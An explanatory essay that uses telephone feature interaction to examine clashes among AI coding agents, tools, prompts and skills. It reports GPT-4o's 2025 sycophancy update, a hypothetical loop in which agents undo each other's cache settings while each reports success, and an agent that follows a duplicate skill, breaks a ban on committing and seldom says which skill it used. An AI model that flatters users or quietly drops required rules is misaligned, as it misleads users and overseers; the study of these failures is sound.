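2. Alice's feature calls Alice, and at the same moment Bob's feature calls Bob.
3. Each feature then tries the other person and finds the line busy.
4. Both give up, wait for the same time and start again.

This can go on indefinitely, although both telephones are free between attempts and a single call would satisfy both people. Dropping the call doesn't help, because each feature responds by retrying. Adding a random delay before each retry would help. Suppose each feature waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 10, and a one-second lead is enough to get through. The features then have a 10% chance of clashing on each retry, and a 0.1% chance of clashing three times in a row.

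AI agents could get into a similar loop through shared code or settings. Suppose one agent, which has to keep a shop's pages fast, sets the cache to store prices for an hour. Another, which has to keep prices up to date, cuts the time to one minute. The pages slow down, the first agent restores the hour, and the loop continues, while each agent can truthfully report that it fixed a problem.

Random delays would not end this loop, because the two goals conflict. A single agreed rule for the contested setting might end it, as in Bocovich and Atlee's work on cars. For example, the owner could decide that the cache keeps prices for five minutes, and neither agent could change that alone.

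Among the coding experiments, the closest measured example comes from Mediratta and colleagues, whose second agent sometimes overwrote the first agent's work. The first agent had already finished, so the experiment could not show whether that agent would have changed the code back. A project could measure such loops from its own history by counting how often a line or setting returns to an earlier value after different agents have edited it. It could also stop both agents after the second reversal and ask the owner which goal matters more.

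## Can a system be built so that separate changes combine safely?

Designers can make separate changes much safer to combine by deciding in advance where each change attaches and which one acts first. AT&T built two telephone services this way, and the developers of one reported very few bugs in its features. But the method relies on features that people can add and remove without editing the base system, and AI agents make many of their changes by rewriting that system.

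### A chain of boxes

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), an architecture for telephone services, in December 1996. By then, features had made telephone software very hard to change. In a 2003 talk, *From Architecture to Requirements*, Zave put the productivity of developers working on one large switch at "1 line of code per meeting".

In DFC, each feature is a box, a program that runs alongside the others. An internal call joins one box to the next. It carries signals in both directions, along with any sound or video, and has no features of its own. A router builds a chain of boxes while it sets up the customer's call. Suppose Alice calls Bob:

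1. Alice's telephone sends a setup signal containing her address and Bob's.
2. The router looks up Alice's features for outgoing calls and connects the one that comes first in the order of precedence. That box passes the signal on, and the router adds the next.
3. When Alice has no more outgoing features, the router adds Bob's features for incoming calls in the same way.
4. When Bob has no more features either, the router connects his telephone.

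If one of Bob's boxes changes the destination to Carol, the router adds Carol's incoming features before it connects her telephone. This would prevent the fault described earlier, in which a forwarded call rang Carol's telephone even though she had turned on Do Not Disturb.

Bond, Cheung and colleagues, in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, define three properties that every box should have:

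- **Transparency:** when a box has nothing to do, nobody can observe that it is there.
- **Autonomy:** when a box has something to do, it can do it without help.
- **Context-independence:** a box doesn't need to know what is at the other end of its internal calls.

Transparency limits the damage a new feature can do. When a friend calls Bob, a box that blocks unwanted callers has nothing to do, so the rest of the chain behaves as if the box were absent. If Voice Mail worked for such a call before Bob had the blocking feature, it will still work. The two features can interact only on a call where both have something to do.

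### Which box comes first?

One of Zave's examples is such a call. Bob has Call Blocking and Voice Mail. When someone on his blocked list calls, Call Blocking plays a ringing sound to the caller but doesn't ring any telephone. Voice Mail offers to take a message when nobody answers. Each feature works on its own, and different people may have written them at different times.

Suppose the router adds Voice Mail first:

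1. An unwanted caller's setup signal reaches the Voice Mail box, which passes it on and waits for somebody to answer.
2. The Call Blocking box finds the caller on Bob's list. It sends back the ringing sound and doesn't pass the setup signal on.
3. Nobody answers, so Voice Mail takes a message from the person Bob blocked.

If Call Blocking comes first, it stops the setup signal before the router adds Voice Mail. The unwanted caller hears ringing until they hang up, and Bob's friends can still leave messages. Nobody had to edit either feature. This is still an interaction by the three-step definition, but one that Bob wants.

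*Ordering Features by Category* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2012) gives an example with three telephone features. Return Call records a caller's number so that the subscriber can call back. If Voice Mail is set to answer every call and comes first, Return Call never receives the call and records nothing, so Return Call should come before Voice Mail. Call Blocking should come before both, because Zimmer and Atlee want the system to treat a blocked call as if it had never happened. Of the six possible orders, only Call Blocking, then Return Call, then Voice Mail meets these conditions.

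The number of ways to order features grows even faster than the number of combinations. Zimmer and Atlee collected 352 telephone features, and the number of ways to order them has 746 digits. They made the problem manageable by sorting the features into 14 categories, such as blocking, redirecting and billing. They then wrote principles for how calls should behave, some compulsory and others to be followed where possible. A program simulated calls to find the orders of categories that satisfied all the compulsory principles and broke the fewest others.

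People still have to write the principles and decide what they mean. One principle is that the system should record every call except those it blocks or passes to someone or something acting for the subscriber, such as a voice mail server. Taken literally, this exempts calls that go to voice mail, but Zimmer and Atlee want Return Call to record those calls before Voice Mail answers. Zimmer and Atlee also believe that only a human expert can order the features within a category. For example, two features may redirect the same call to different places, and their general purpose doesn't show which should take priority.

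Zimmer and Atlee did not try to settle most conflicts between a caller's features and those of the person called, because there is no agreement on what should happen. The earlier case of A, B and C is one of these conflicts. A's screening box acts before any of B's boxes, whatever order B's features are in.

### Limits on what a box can change

Preventing some interactions requires a rule about what a feature may do. In an earlier example, Bob's forwarding feature replaced Alice's number with his own, so Carol's blocking feature let Alice through. The router adds Carol's features only after Bob's box has forwarded the call, so it can't place them before Bob's. Zave's solution is to forbid features for incoming calls from changing the caller's address. Carol's box then receives Alice's number and blocks the call.

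Another of Zave's rules is that a feature may only replace a call's destination with a more concrete one, such as a person in place of a group, or a telephone in place of a person. This prevents some endless loops, because a call can never return to an earlier destination if every change makes the destination more concrete. Suppose Alice's office telephone forwards calls to her personal address, and a mobility service sends calls for that address to wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends each call back to the office telephone, which forwards it again. Zave's rule allows the service to replace Alice's personal address with her office telephone, but does not allow the office telephone to forward the call to her personal address.

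A drawback of the rule is that people would have to call Alice's personal address instead of the office number they already have. Zave also acknowledged that old features and untrusted networks might not follow the rules, and that one of the rules was deliberately too strict and excluded a legitimate case.

A fixed order can also give a poor result when a call fails. Suppose a customer calls a sales group and the group's feature selects Bob, whose mobile phone is off. Bob's personal Voice Mail takes a message, although the customer would rather speak to another salesperson. His Voice Mail box receives the failure signal first because it is closer to his telephone than the group's box. The router cannot reverse the order of the two boxes, because it adds Bob's features only after the group's box has chosen him. Zave suggested that boxes could coordinate by passing a token along the chain,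 which would let one take priority without any box having to identify the others.

### Two services at AT&T

AT&T used DFC in CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's history, the team took two months to deliver eleven advanced features for the first customer trial. CallVantage later served 100,000 customers and won two industry awards for its voice quality and features.

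A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. Bond and colleagues report very few bugs in the feature code, and say that features were easy to add and remove in later releases. Most maintenance problems came from connecting the service to other internet telephone equipment, which was still immature.

This is good evidence that the architecture worked in a commercial product, but it doesn't show how much DFC contributed to the success. The team included one of DFC's inventors and reused code from earlier services. Bond and colleagues do not give a bug count or compare their work with a similar project that used another design. They also analysed the interactions while designing the features, so the architecture did not remove the need for that analysis.

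The team later built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day. *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment* (Cheung and Smith, 2009) compares two designs for the service, one under an early version of DFC and one under SIP Servlets, a Java standard for internet telephone software. The designs differed greatly, which Cheung and Smith attribute partly to how settled the requirements were, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from the architecture.

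Zave's assessment in *Modularity in Distributed Feature Composition* (2010) is based on 12 years of experience and these two services. Zave's list of papers, *About Feature Interaction*, says the paper covers five classes of feature interaction and how DFC manages each. The list presents interactions as a by-product of modularity, so even Zave, who invented the architecture, did not expect to eliminate them.

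DFC also influenced other telephone software. The Java Community Process, which develops Java standards, wanted to let several SIP Servlet applications act on the same call. Cheung and Purdy (2008) built a router based on DFC for the new version of the SIP Servlet standard.

Even so, Bond and colleagues called DFC a "radical and unpopular technology" in the industry, including at AT&T, because it put modularity ahead of speed and existing standards. They struggled throughout the project to make the software faster, though it eventually performed about as well as the alternatives.

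Zave made most of the progress described in the 2003 talk after giving up on accommodating every older system. The talk's main advice was to "be domain-specific", and DFC takes advantage of a domain in which one group can set the rules for every box and a call has a natural path from one person to another. Even within telephony, features such as call waiting complicate this path because they join several calls.

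Some other software can also be arranged as a chain. A website can pass each request through separate steps, such as checking the visitor's login and then compressing the page. But a shop's refund page, bulk price updates and nightly sales report may all use the same prices without passing data through one another, so there is no obvious chain to put them in. It is also harder to impose one set of rules when an agent's tools come from several companies.

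### Keeping code apart

Programmers have more general ways to separate changes. An extension point lets developers attach new code without editing the base system. A sandbox restricts what data and services the new code can reach. Developers can also limit how different parts of a program use each other, or who may edit each file.

| Method | What it restricts | A conflict it can miss |
|---|---|---|
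| Extension point | Where new code attaches | Two discounts apply to the same order |
| Sandbox | What new code can reach | Two plug-ins email the same customer |
| Narrow interface | How other code can use a part | A function starts returning a different unit |
| File ownership | Who can edit a file | Two files rely on different assumptions |

Extension points are the closest to DFC, and order matters in both. Suppose a shop lets agents attach discounts to its checkout. One agent adds 20% off, and another adds $10 off. A $100 order costs $70 if the percentage is applied first and $72 if it is applied last. Neither agent has edited the other's code, but the shop's owner still has to choose the order or decide that customers can use only one discount.

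Narrow interfaces could have prevented the out-of-date price in Xia and colleagues' opening example. OSGi, a system for building Java programs from modules, requires modules to interact with their surroundings only through public interfaces. If the module that stores prices had followed this rule, the agent adding bulk updates would have had to use the existing update function, which also deletes the cached copy, instead of writing straight to the database. But changing 10,000 prices might then take 10,000 calls to that function instead of one fast operation.

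An interface can also specify what its data means. Bingmann (2026), in *Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare*, recommends giving data named fields with fixed types, so that a compiler can check that both sides match. In the shop, the price function could return a type called Dollars. If one agent changed it to return Cents, a refund page that expected Dollars would fail to build after the merge, before any customer received $1,200. This works only if somebody has defined separate types for the two units.

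File ownership is the weakest protection against this error. If one agent owned the price function and another owned the refund page, they could still cause the error while editing only their own files. Ownership mainly prevents textual conflicts, although an owner who knows the code well may notice other problems during review.

### Does modular code reduce collisions?

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, note that much academic work links a system's design to how it changes over time, and that modular designs are supposed to adapt more easily. We might also expect agents' changes to conflict less often in modular code.

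Tornhill, in *Why Merge Conflicts became the new Agentic Bottleneck*, argues that repeated merge conflicts are a sign of poor structure. The main example is the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where one function combines statistics about code changes, usage reporting and measurements of how long users wait. Agents working on unrelated tasks could therefore end up editing it at the same time. Tornhill recommends splitting such code according to what each part does for users, and thinks better merging tools would treat the symptoms rather than the poor structure.

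This is a practitioner's argument, and Tornhill doesn't measure how often changes to that function conflicted or whether splitting it helped. The explanation is plausible, but as with the busy files in the 5ESS switch, the cause could be the code's importance rather than its structure.

In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents did much better when they only had to agree on an interface than when both had to change the same code. This supports dividing work at an interface, but only indirectly, because the two groups of tasks were different and the researchers did not reorganise any code to see whether the same tasks became easier to combine.

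Splitting code into more files can also hide a conflict. Suppose all of a shop's discounts are in one function, and two agents each add a discount for returning customers. Their edits probably overlap, so Git reports a textual conflict and somebody notices the duplicate. If each discount has its own file, both changes merge cleanly and returning customers get the discount twice. Counting only textual conflicts would make the split look like an improvement.

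A fair test would give agents the same tasks in two versions of a program that behave identically, one with tangled code and one with clear modules. Researchers would then have to run the merged programs as well as count the textual conflicts.

### Additions that can be removed

A telephone subscriber who switches off Call Blocking gets back the service they had before, because the feature never altered the code for ordinary calls. A pull request may rewrite shared code, and reverting it becomes risky once other changes rely on it.

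Bingmann describes a program as a network of parts that depend on one another. Little or nothing depends on the leaf parts, so a developer can rewrite one from scratch. Inner parts support many others. An Anthropic talk that Bingmann discusses recommended using agents for leaf parts while people kept their understanding of the core. Bingmann wants agents to change inner parts too, guided by interfaces, tests and documentation.

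In the shop, the new refund page is a leaf and the price function is an inner part. But the page will stop being a leaf if another agent writes an accounts report that uses the page's code to add up refunds. Deleting the page would then break the report. To keep a module removable, developers have to stop other code from depending on it, or at least record any code that does.

New pages, reports, file formats, connections to outside services and temporary workarounds are good candidates for removable modules. Bond and colleagues put their fixes for shortcomings in other telephone equipment into separate boxes so that they could remove them later. A cache can also be removable if every price look-up and update passes through it. Switching it off would then make the shop slower without changing any prices.

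Most bug fixes are harder to confine to a module because the fault is in the base system. An agent could leave a faulty function alone and add a module that corrects its output, but the next developer would then have to understand both. Renaming a function, reorganising code or changing the format of stored data also means changing the base. An agent might build a new feature as a module and still need to edit the base in a few places to connect it.

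Keeping changes removable takes work as well. Somebody has to guess where future features will need extension points and build them there. Each extension point limits later changes to the base. If 40 discount modules expect prices in dollars, a shop that moves to cents has to update all 40 or keep converting prices for them. Modules that must not depend on each other may also contain copies of the same code, so a bug in that code has to be fixed in every copy.

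AI agents reduce some of this work. Bingmann points out that an agent can rename a function and update every use of it across thousands of files, a job people often put off. But agents also make it easier to edit the base instead of building a module, and a change to thousands of files can conflict with much of the other work in progress.

Developers can make some edits to the base safer by adding new code before they remove the old. Bingmann describes keeping an old function while adding a new version beside it. The shop could move from dollars to cents this way:

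1. One agent adds a function that returns prices in cents and leaves the dollar function alone. A refund page that another agent wrote using the old function still refunds $12 on a $12 order.
2. Agents switch the existing code to the new function, a few files at a time.
3. When no merged code uses the old function, an agent deletes it.

The first step is monotonic for prices, because the old function still returns dollars. But the shop then has two price functions for a while, and agents may keep using the old one if nobody finishes the migration. The last step is not monotonic, because deleting the old function can break a waiting pull request that still calls it. That failure is visible, though. Even if the tests missed it, a customer who asked for a refund would get an error message instead of $1,200.

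## What changes when the parts are tools, prompts and models?

Tools, prompts and models interact mostly through text that a model reads, and when instructions in that text conflict, the model usually resolves the conflict without telling the user. In one experiment, models followed almost all of a set of instructions when it was the only set they had, but less than two-thirds of it when they also had another set for the same job. Different makers also supply the parts and update them separately, as happened with telephone services after deregulation.

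### What an agent is made of

An agent toolchain is the combination of tools, prompts, instructions, memory and models that makes up a working AI agent. The online shop from earlier examples might use an agent with these parts:

| Part | What it does | Who might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and decides what to do next | The AI company that trains it |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions for every session | The maker of the agent product |
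| Tool descriptions | Explain which programs the agent can run, and how | Each tool's maker |
| Skills | Give instructions for one kind of task | The shop's staff, or strangers who share them online |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier sessions | The agent |

Before each step, software combines the relevant texts with the user's request. The model reads the combined text and either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the software adds the output to the text for the next step. A sentence in one part can therefore change how the model uses any other part.

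Changes to these parts can also bypass the shop's usual checks. If a payment company rewrites the description of its refund tool on its own server, the shop's code stays the same, so the shop's merge queue has nothing to test.

Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. A program called a server offers the tools. The application that runs the agent, called the host, gets a list of tools from the server, shows it to the model, and passes on the model's calls. A call might name the tool "search" and supply the word "otters". In the July 2026 version, each request is independent of earlier ones. A server that needs to keep information between calls can give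 the model a reference to include in later ones.

The Model Context Protocol project's design principles require servers to combine easily without being able to "see into" each other. This protects private data, but it also prevents a tool's maker from checking what else an agent has installed.

A shared format doesn't ensure that tools work together. Calder and colleagues warned that standardising the syntax of interfaces does not prevent feature interactions, because engineers also have to specify what the data means. For example, two payment tools might both accept a number called "amount", one in dollars and the other in cents. Agents have an advantage over telephone switches here, because a tool's description can name the unit in plain English and the model can convert the amount, provided the tool's maker remembered to include the unit.

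### Services from rival companies

After deregulation, rival telephone companies had reason to keep the details of their services private. According to Calder and colleagues, most known methods would still work when one company supplied all the services, because it could examine its own designs. When the services came from different companies, only runtime methods that needed no detailed knowledge of them would work. The feature manager that tried out each feature's response was one of the few such methods.

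Agent toolchains are more open than telephone networks in some ways. Skills are text files that anyone who installs them can read, and some companies publish their agents' system prompts. The host also handles every tool call, so it is well placed to act as a feature manager. But a tool on another company's server can run private code, and even the company that trained a model cannot fully predict its behaviour.

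Calder and colleagues thought companies would check their own bundles of services but probably wouldn't check them against competitors' services unless a regulator stepped in. They also asked who should fix a clash between two companies' services: the service providers, their suppliers, the network operator or even the users. The shop would have the same difficulty if its payment tool clashed with its email tool, since each maker could show that its own tool worked.

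### Two harmless features and a secret

In one of Zave's examples, two harmless email features together reveal someone's identity. Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address. A remailer, a service that hides people's real addresses, forwards Alice's replies to him. Bob then goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply:

1. Alice writes to the anonymous address.
2. The remailer changes the destination to Bob's real address and leaves Alice's address as the sender.
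3. The automatic reply feature sees a message from Alice to Bob, and answers Alice from Bob's real address.
4. Alice reads the reply and learns who her correspondent is.

Both features work as their makers intended, and nobody has attacked the system. The remailer could prevent the leak by also replacing Alice's address with one that sends Bob's reply back through the remailer, so that it can remove his address. But that might not be enough if the text of the reply names Bob, as in "Bob is on holiday".

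An agent's tools could leak information in a similar way. Suppose employees type feedback about their manager into a shared document, and one tool removes their names from the text. Another tool uses the document's editing history to add a list of contributors to any document the agent shares. If the agent removes the names and then shares the document with the manager, the manager learns who wrote the feedback.

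Checking each tool's permissions would not reveal the problem. The feedback tool needs to read the names but doesn't publish them, and the names of a document's contributors are seldom secret. The host might not detect the problem either, because the second tool could get the names directly from the document service. A safer check would search the finished document for employees' names before the manager can open it.

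### Parts without a specification

A learned component, such as a language model, has no full specification. Kästner and colleagues compare a program that calculates taxes with one that captions photographs. Each part of the tax program gives an answer that is either right or wrong, so an engineer can find the part at fault. A photograph has many acceptable captions, and people disagree about which are good. Engineers train a model to write captions because they cannot write down the rules for a good one.

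Their main example is a captioning system that Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. It had three learned parts:

1. A visual detector looked for objects in the photograph and gave each one a confidence score.
2. A language model used the names of those objects to write 500 possible captions.
3. A ranker compared the captions with the photograph and picked one.

The system gave one photograph the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender, but with low confidence. The language model had written the odd sentence but ranked it only 108th out of 500, and the ranker then chose it. Each part contributed to the mistake and could have prevented it, so it is hard to say which one the engineers should fix.

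Improving one part could also make the whole system worse. In another photograph, a teddy bear wearing glasses sat on a keyboard, and the system's caption wrongly mentioned a computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by removing the computer and giving every real object full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the glasses now carried more weight, and that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person wearing them than to a teddy bear wearing them.

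In ordinary software, fixing one of two errors that cancel each other out can also make the result worse, but a specification would show that the remaining error was already there. In the captioning system, however, inventing a plausible person may be acceptable behaviour for the language model, which is never given the photograph.

Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary software also has only informal or partial specifications. Language models therefore differ from it in degree. When asked, a programmer can usually decide what a refund function should do, but no one can list the correct response to every request a language model might receive.

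### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a case in which a product's behaviour worsened after several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

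OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them into one model. One update, which made the model sycophantic, included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

Part of the explanation concerns reward signals, the scores used in training to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

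For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. The honest answer still wins by 0.1 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 if both are added.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and most results looked good. Users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Testing the combination was not enough without a test for the behaviour that went wrong, as with the telephone properties that nobody wrote down.

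This is a plausible case of feature interaction, but OpenAI did not report the result of training the model with each change left out in turn. The ratings signal might have caused most of the problem by itself.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes:

| Change | Active in 2026 | What went wrong |
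|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | The agent wrote worse code |

These were mostly separate faults. The limit on length began six days after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug, so it could not have interacted with either earlier change. Those earlier two overlapped for 12 days and might have made each other worse, but each caused complaints that Anthropic could explain without the other. Anthropic found that the changes together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline because they affected different users at different times.

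In a clearer case of interaction, a separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The limit on length may have been part of another interaction, since Anthropic blames it "in combination with other prompt changes". The company had tested the limit for weeks without finding a problem. Later, its engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic does not give a result for the limit without the other prompt changes, so it could have been a bad instruction on its own.

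Anthropic added the line because a new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, but the line also applied to two older models and made their work worse. The company has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

### Telling an interaction from several faults

To separate an interaction from two faults, a company needs to measure the system with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. Write Y₀, Y_A, Y_B and Y_AB for the four results. The effect that belongs to the combination is

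I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its tests with neither change, 77% with change A and 78% with change B. If it passes 75% with both, I is zero, and the company has two separate faults. If it passes 65% with both, I is −10 percentage points, so the combination causes further harm.

This measure can disagree with the telephone definition. In the example with reward signals, the honest answer's lead is 0.3 with neither new signal, 0.1 with either one, and −0.1 with both, so I is zero. But the honest answer wins with each signal alone and loses with both, so the signals interact according to the telephone definition. The two can disagree because small harms can add up until the system crosses a limit.

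*SkillFusion* (2026), a study of agents that use several skills, includes a comparison of this kind on 164 programming tasks, with 20 runs for each condition. The success rate was 82.3% with a single skill. It fell by 10.7 percentage points with directly conflicting instructions, 6.5 points with redundant ones and 4.7 points with competing preferences. With all three problems present, it fell by 19.2 points, slightly less than the 21.9-point sum of the separate losses.

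Interactions take more testing to detect than ordinary faults. If an agent passes about 80% of independent tests, a drop of 3 percentage points is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) after about 1,400 runs of each version. Measuring a 3-point interaction with the same precision takes about 2,800 runs of each of the four versions, or four times as many runs in total.

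### Contradictory instructions

A system prompt can contain conflicts even if one company wrote all of it. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided a 1,490-line version of Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 possible conflicts or overlaps between them. Four were direct contradictions. In one, an instruction to "ALWAYS" use a to-do list tool conflicted with another to "NEVER" use it while committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history).

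A contradiction in the text may not cause a fault, because a model may sensibly treat the ban as an exception to the general rule. Zave lists exceptions to general features among the common causes of feature interaction. Mason examined only the text of the prompt, so the study doesn't show how often the model chose wrongly. Simple checks could have detected 20 of the 21 conflicts, which suggests that such conflicts are easy to find.

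Mason also describes a possible gap between two parts of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. One tool saves a user's preferences. When a conversation gets too long, a separate prompt summarises it in a fixed format with no place for those preferences. Mason concludes that the summary must lose them. If so, each part does its own job correctly, but nobody has specified what has to pass between them.

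This conclusion also needs a test, because the program might store the preferences elsewhere and load them again. Mason cites a Google bug report as confirmation, but Google had fixed a different fault, an endless loop in the summarising process.

Another of Mason's studies, *Imperative Interference* (2026), did test how instructions affect each other. Mason removed 22 of Claude Code's instruction blocks one at a time and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the prompt. Removing any block made the overall score worse in English, but removing most blocks improved it after translation into Spanish.

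For example, removing an instruction not to estimate how long work would take lowered the English score by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the Spanish score by 0.078. The score is an average over 22 tests, so a single failed test can lower it by at most 0.045. Removing the instruction must therefore have affected how the model followed other instructions.

Changing the model could reverse the effect of an instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1 on a test of the rules for committing code when the prompt was in English and 0 when it was in Mandarin. Gemini Flash 2.0 did the opposite. A company that changes its agent's model therefore can't assume the old prompt will work the same way.

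These results are suggestive but imprecise. Mason ran each test only three times and often had a model judge its own answers. The average effect of removing pairs of instructions in Spanish was also close to zero.

### Two skills for one job

Developers can easily install two skills that do the same job, for example one from their team and one from a public collection. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the skills in 20,947 public code repositories and estimated that nearly a quarter of installed skills had another skill for the same job installed beside them.

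In one of their tests, a skill called "checkpoint" saved notes about unfinished work and forbade any change to the project's version history. The researchers added a similar skill, "checkpoint-2", that lacked this ban. The agent used the new skill and committed the work. It still completed the task, so a check that looked only for the saved notes would have passed.

Yan and colleagues ran 312 pairs of skills in Claude Code with three models. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9. Similarity therefore accounted for about 14 points of the decline. The share of completed tasks did not fall.

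They also checked up to three distinctive requirements of the original skill in each run. The agent met 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that the similar skill didn't share. This average loss is small because the agent still used the original skill in most runs, but missing even one requirement can matter a great deal if it is a safety rule. The user is also unlikely to notice, because when the similar skill replaced the original, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used only 0.9% of the time.

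The skill an agent uses can also depend on the product it runs in. If a developer and a project each have a skill with the same name, Claude Code uses the developer's, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI use the project's, and OpenAI's Codex lists both. Two people using different products could therefore install the same files and get different results.

### Following both skills

Sometimes an agent reads both skills. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) tested this in *One Skill Takes Over* with 16 pairs of skills, each containing six rules and a worked example. In one pair, both skills explained how to describe a code change. One required the description to start with "feat:" or a similar label, and the other required a ticket number first. Most of the other rules were compatible, such as adding a line about risk and another about how to undo the change.

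Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when it was alone, but only 61–62% when a second skill directly contradicted one of those rules. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference. The contradiction explains little of the decline, since the models still did 28 to 35 percentage points worse on the five rules in each skill that could always be followed. In 45–78% of the outputs, they followed all the rules found only in one skill and none of those found only in the other.

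The worked examples caused most of this, because each showed a description written according to only one skill and the models copied its format. When Razmara and colleagues ended both files with an example that followed both skills, one skill completely displaced the other in only 1–15% of outputs.

Telling the models which skill had priority did not bring back the missing rules. They followed 62–71% of the rules that could be satisfied together, compared with the 60% they would have followed by obeying one skill and ignoring the other. In the telephone architecture with feature boxes, software enforced the order of precedence, but a language model has to interpret a stated priority and may take it as a reason to ignore the lower-priority skill altogether.

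Merging the two skills into one file worked best. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the merged file, all seven models followed 96–99% of the achievable rules. Newer models may handle separate files better than the models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and several small open models. The decline may also be smaller for ordinary skills, because the researchers wrote the test skills themselves and filled them with strict rules about format.

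Even helpful skills for different jobs can interfere with each other if there are too many. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Song and Wei in which expanding a library to 202 skills lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 21 percentage points on average. The agents failed mostly because they chose the wrong skill or none. A large set of tools could cause the same problem, since the model also has to choose among their descriptions.

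### Checks that stay with each part

Software can redirect an agent that opens the wrong skill before the agent does any damage. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it had not changed any files at that point. Yan and colleagues added a small program that blocked the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill. The agent then switched to the original in 96% of cases, and met the original's distinctive requirements about as often as in runs where it had opened the original first. This method works only if somebody has already decided which skill the agent should use, and it discards any useful rules in the other one.

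A developer can also give each part a test that should pass whatever else is installed. Kästner and colleagues describe this approach for WordPress, a program for building websites. One plug-in replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it changes the last two characters of the weather code, and the forecast never appears. A test supplied with the weather plug-in would detect this when both are active, even if the test's author had never heard of the smiley plug-in.

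The "checkpoint" skill could come with a similar test that prompts the agent to save its notes and then checks that the version history is unchanged. The shop could run each test several times whenever it changes a model, prompt or skill, since an agent's choices vary between runs. It would also have to run the tests on a schedule, because the maker of a remote tool can change it without warning. MCP guarantees at least 12 months' notice before it removes a protocol feature, but that guarantee doesn't cover changes to what an individual tool does.

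## Do copies of one model share mistakes in the code and in its checks?

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so a copy that tests or reviews another copy's code adds less protection than its overall record suggests. Different models also share many mistakes, though somewhat fewer. A fresh copy can still find faults that the author's own tests miss. A weaker model from another company can make good code worse.

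Telephone features clashed partly because separate teams made different assumptions. Copies of one model tend to make the same assumptions as each other, which can help or harm. Suppose one copy writes the code that saves each order's date in the online shop, and another writes the page that reads it. If both habitually put the year first, the two parts fit without any discussion. But suppose the shop's price function returns cents, and the copy that writes the refund page assumes dollars. If a second copy writes a test with the same assumption, and a third reviews both and finds that they agree, the refund error gets past all three.

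### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Several people write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that the majority of them give. The method works best if the programs fail independently, because two of them will then rarely be wrong about the same input.

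Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

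One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two lie either in the same direction, at an angle of 0°, or in opposite directions, at 180°. More than one programmer missed the 180° case, which is easy to forget. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear about this, and a shared teacher cannot explain the pattern because programs from different universities failed together.

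The experiment covered one task, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper warned that the method could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but did not call it useless.

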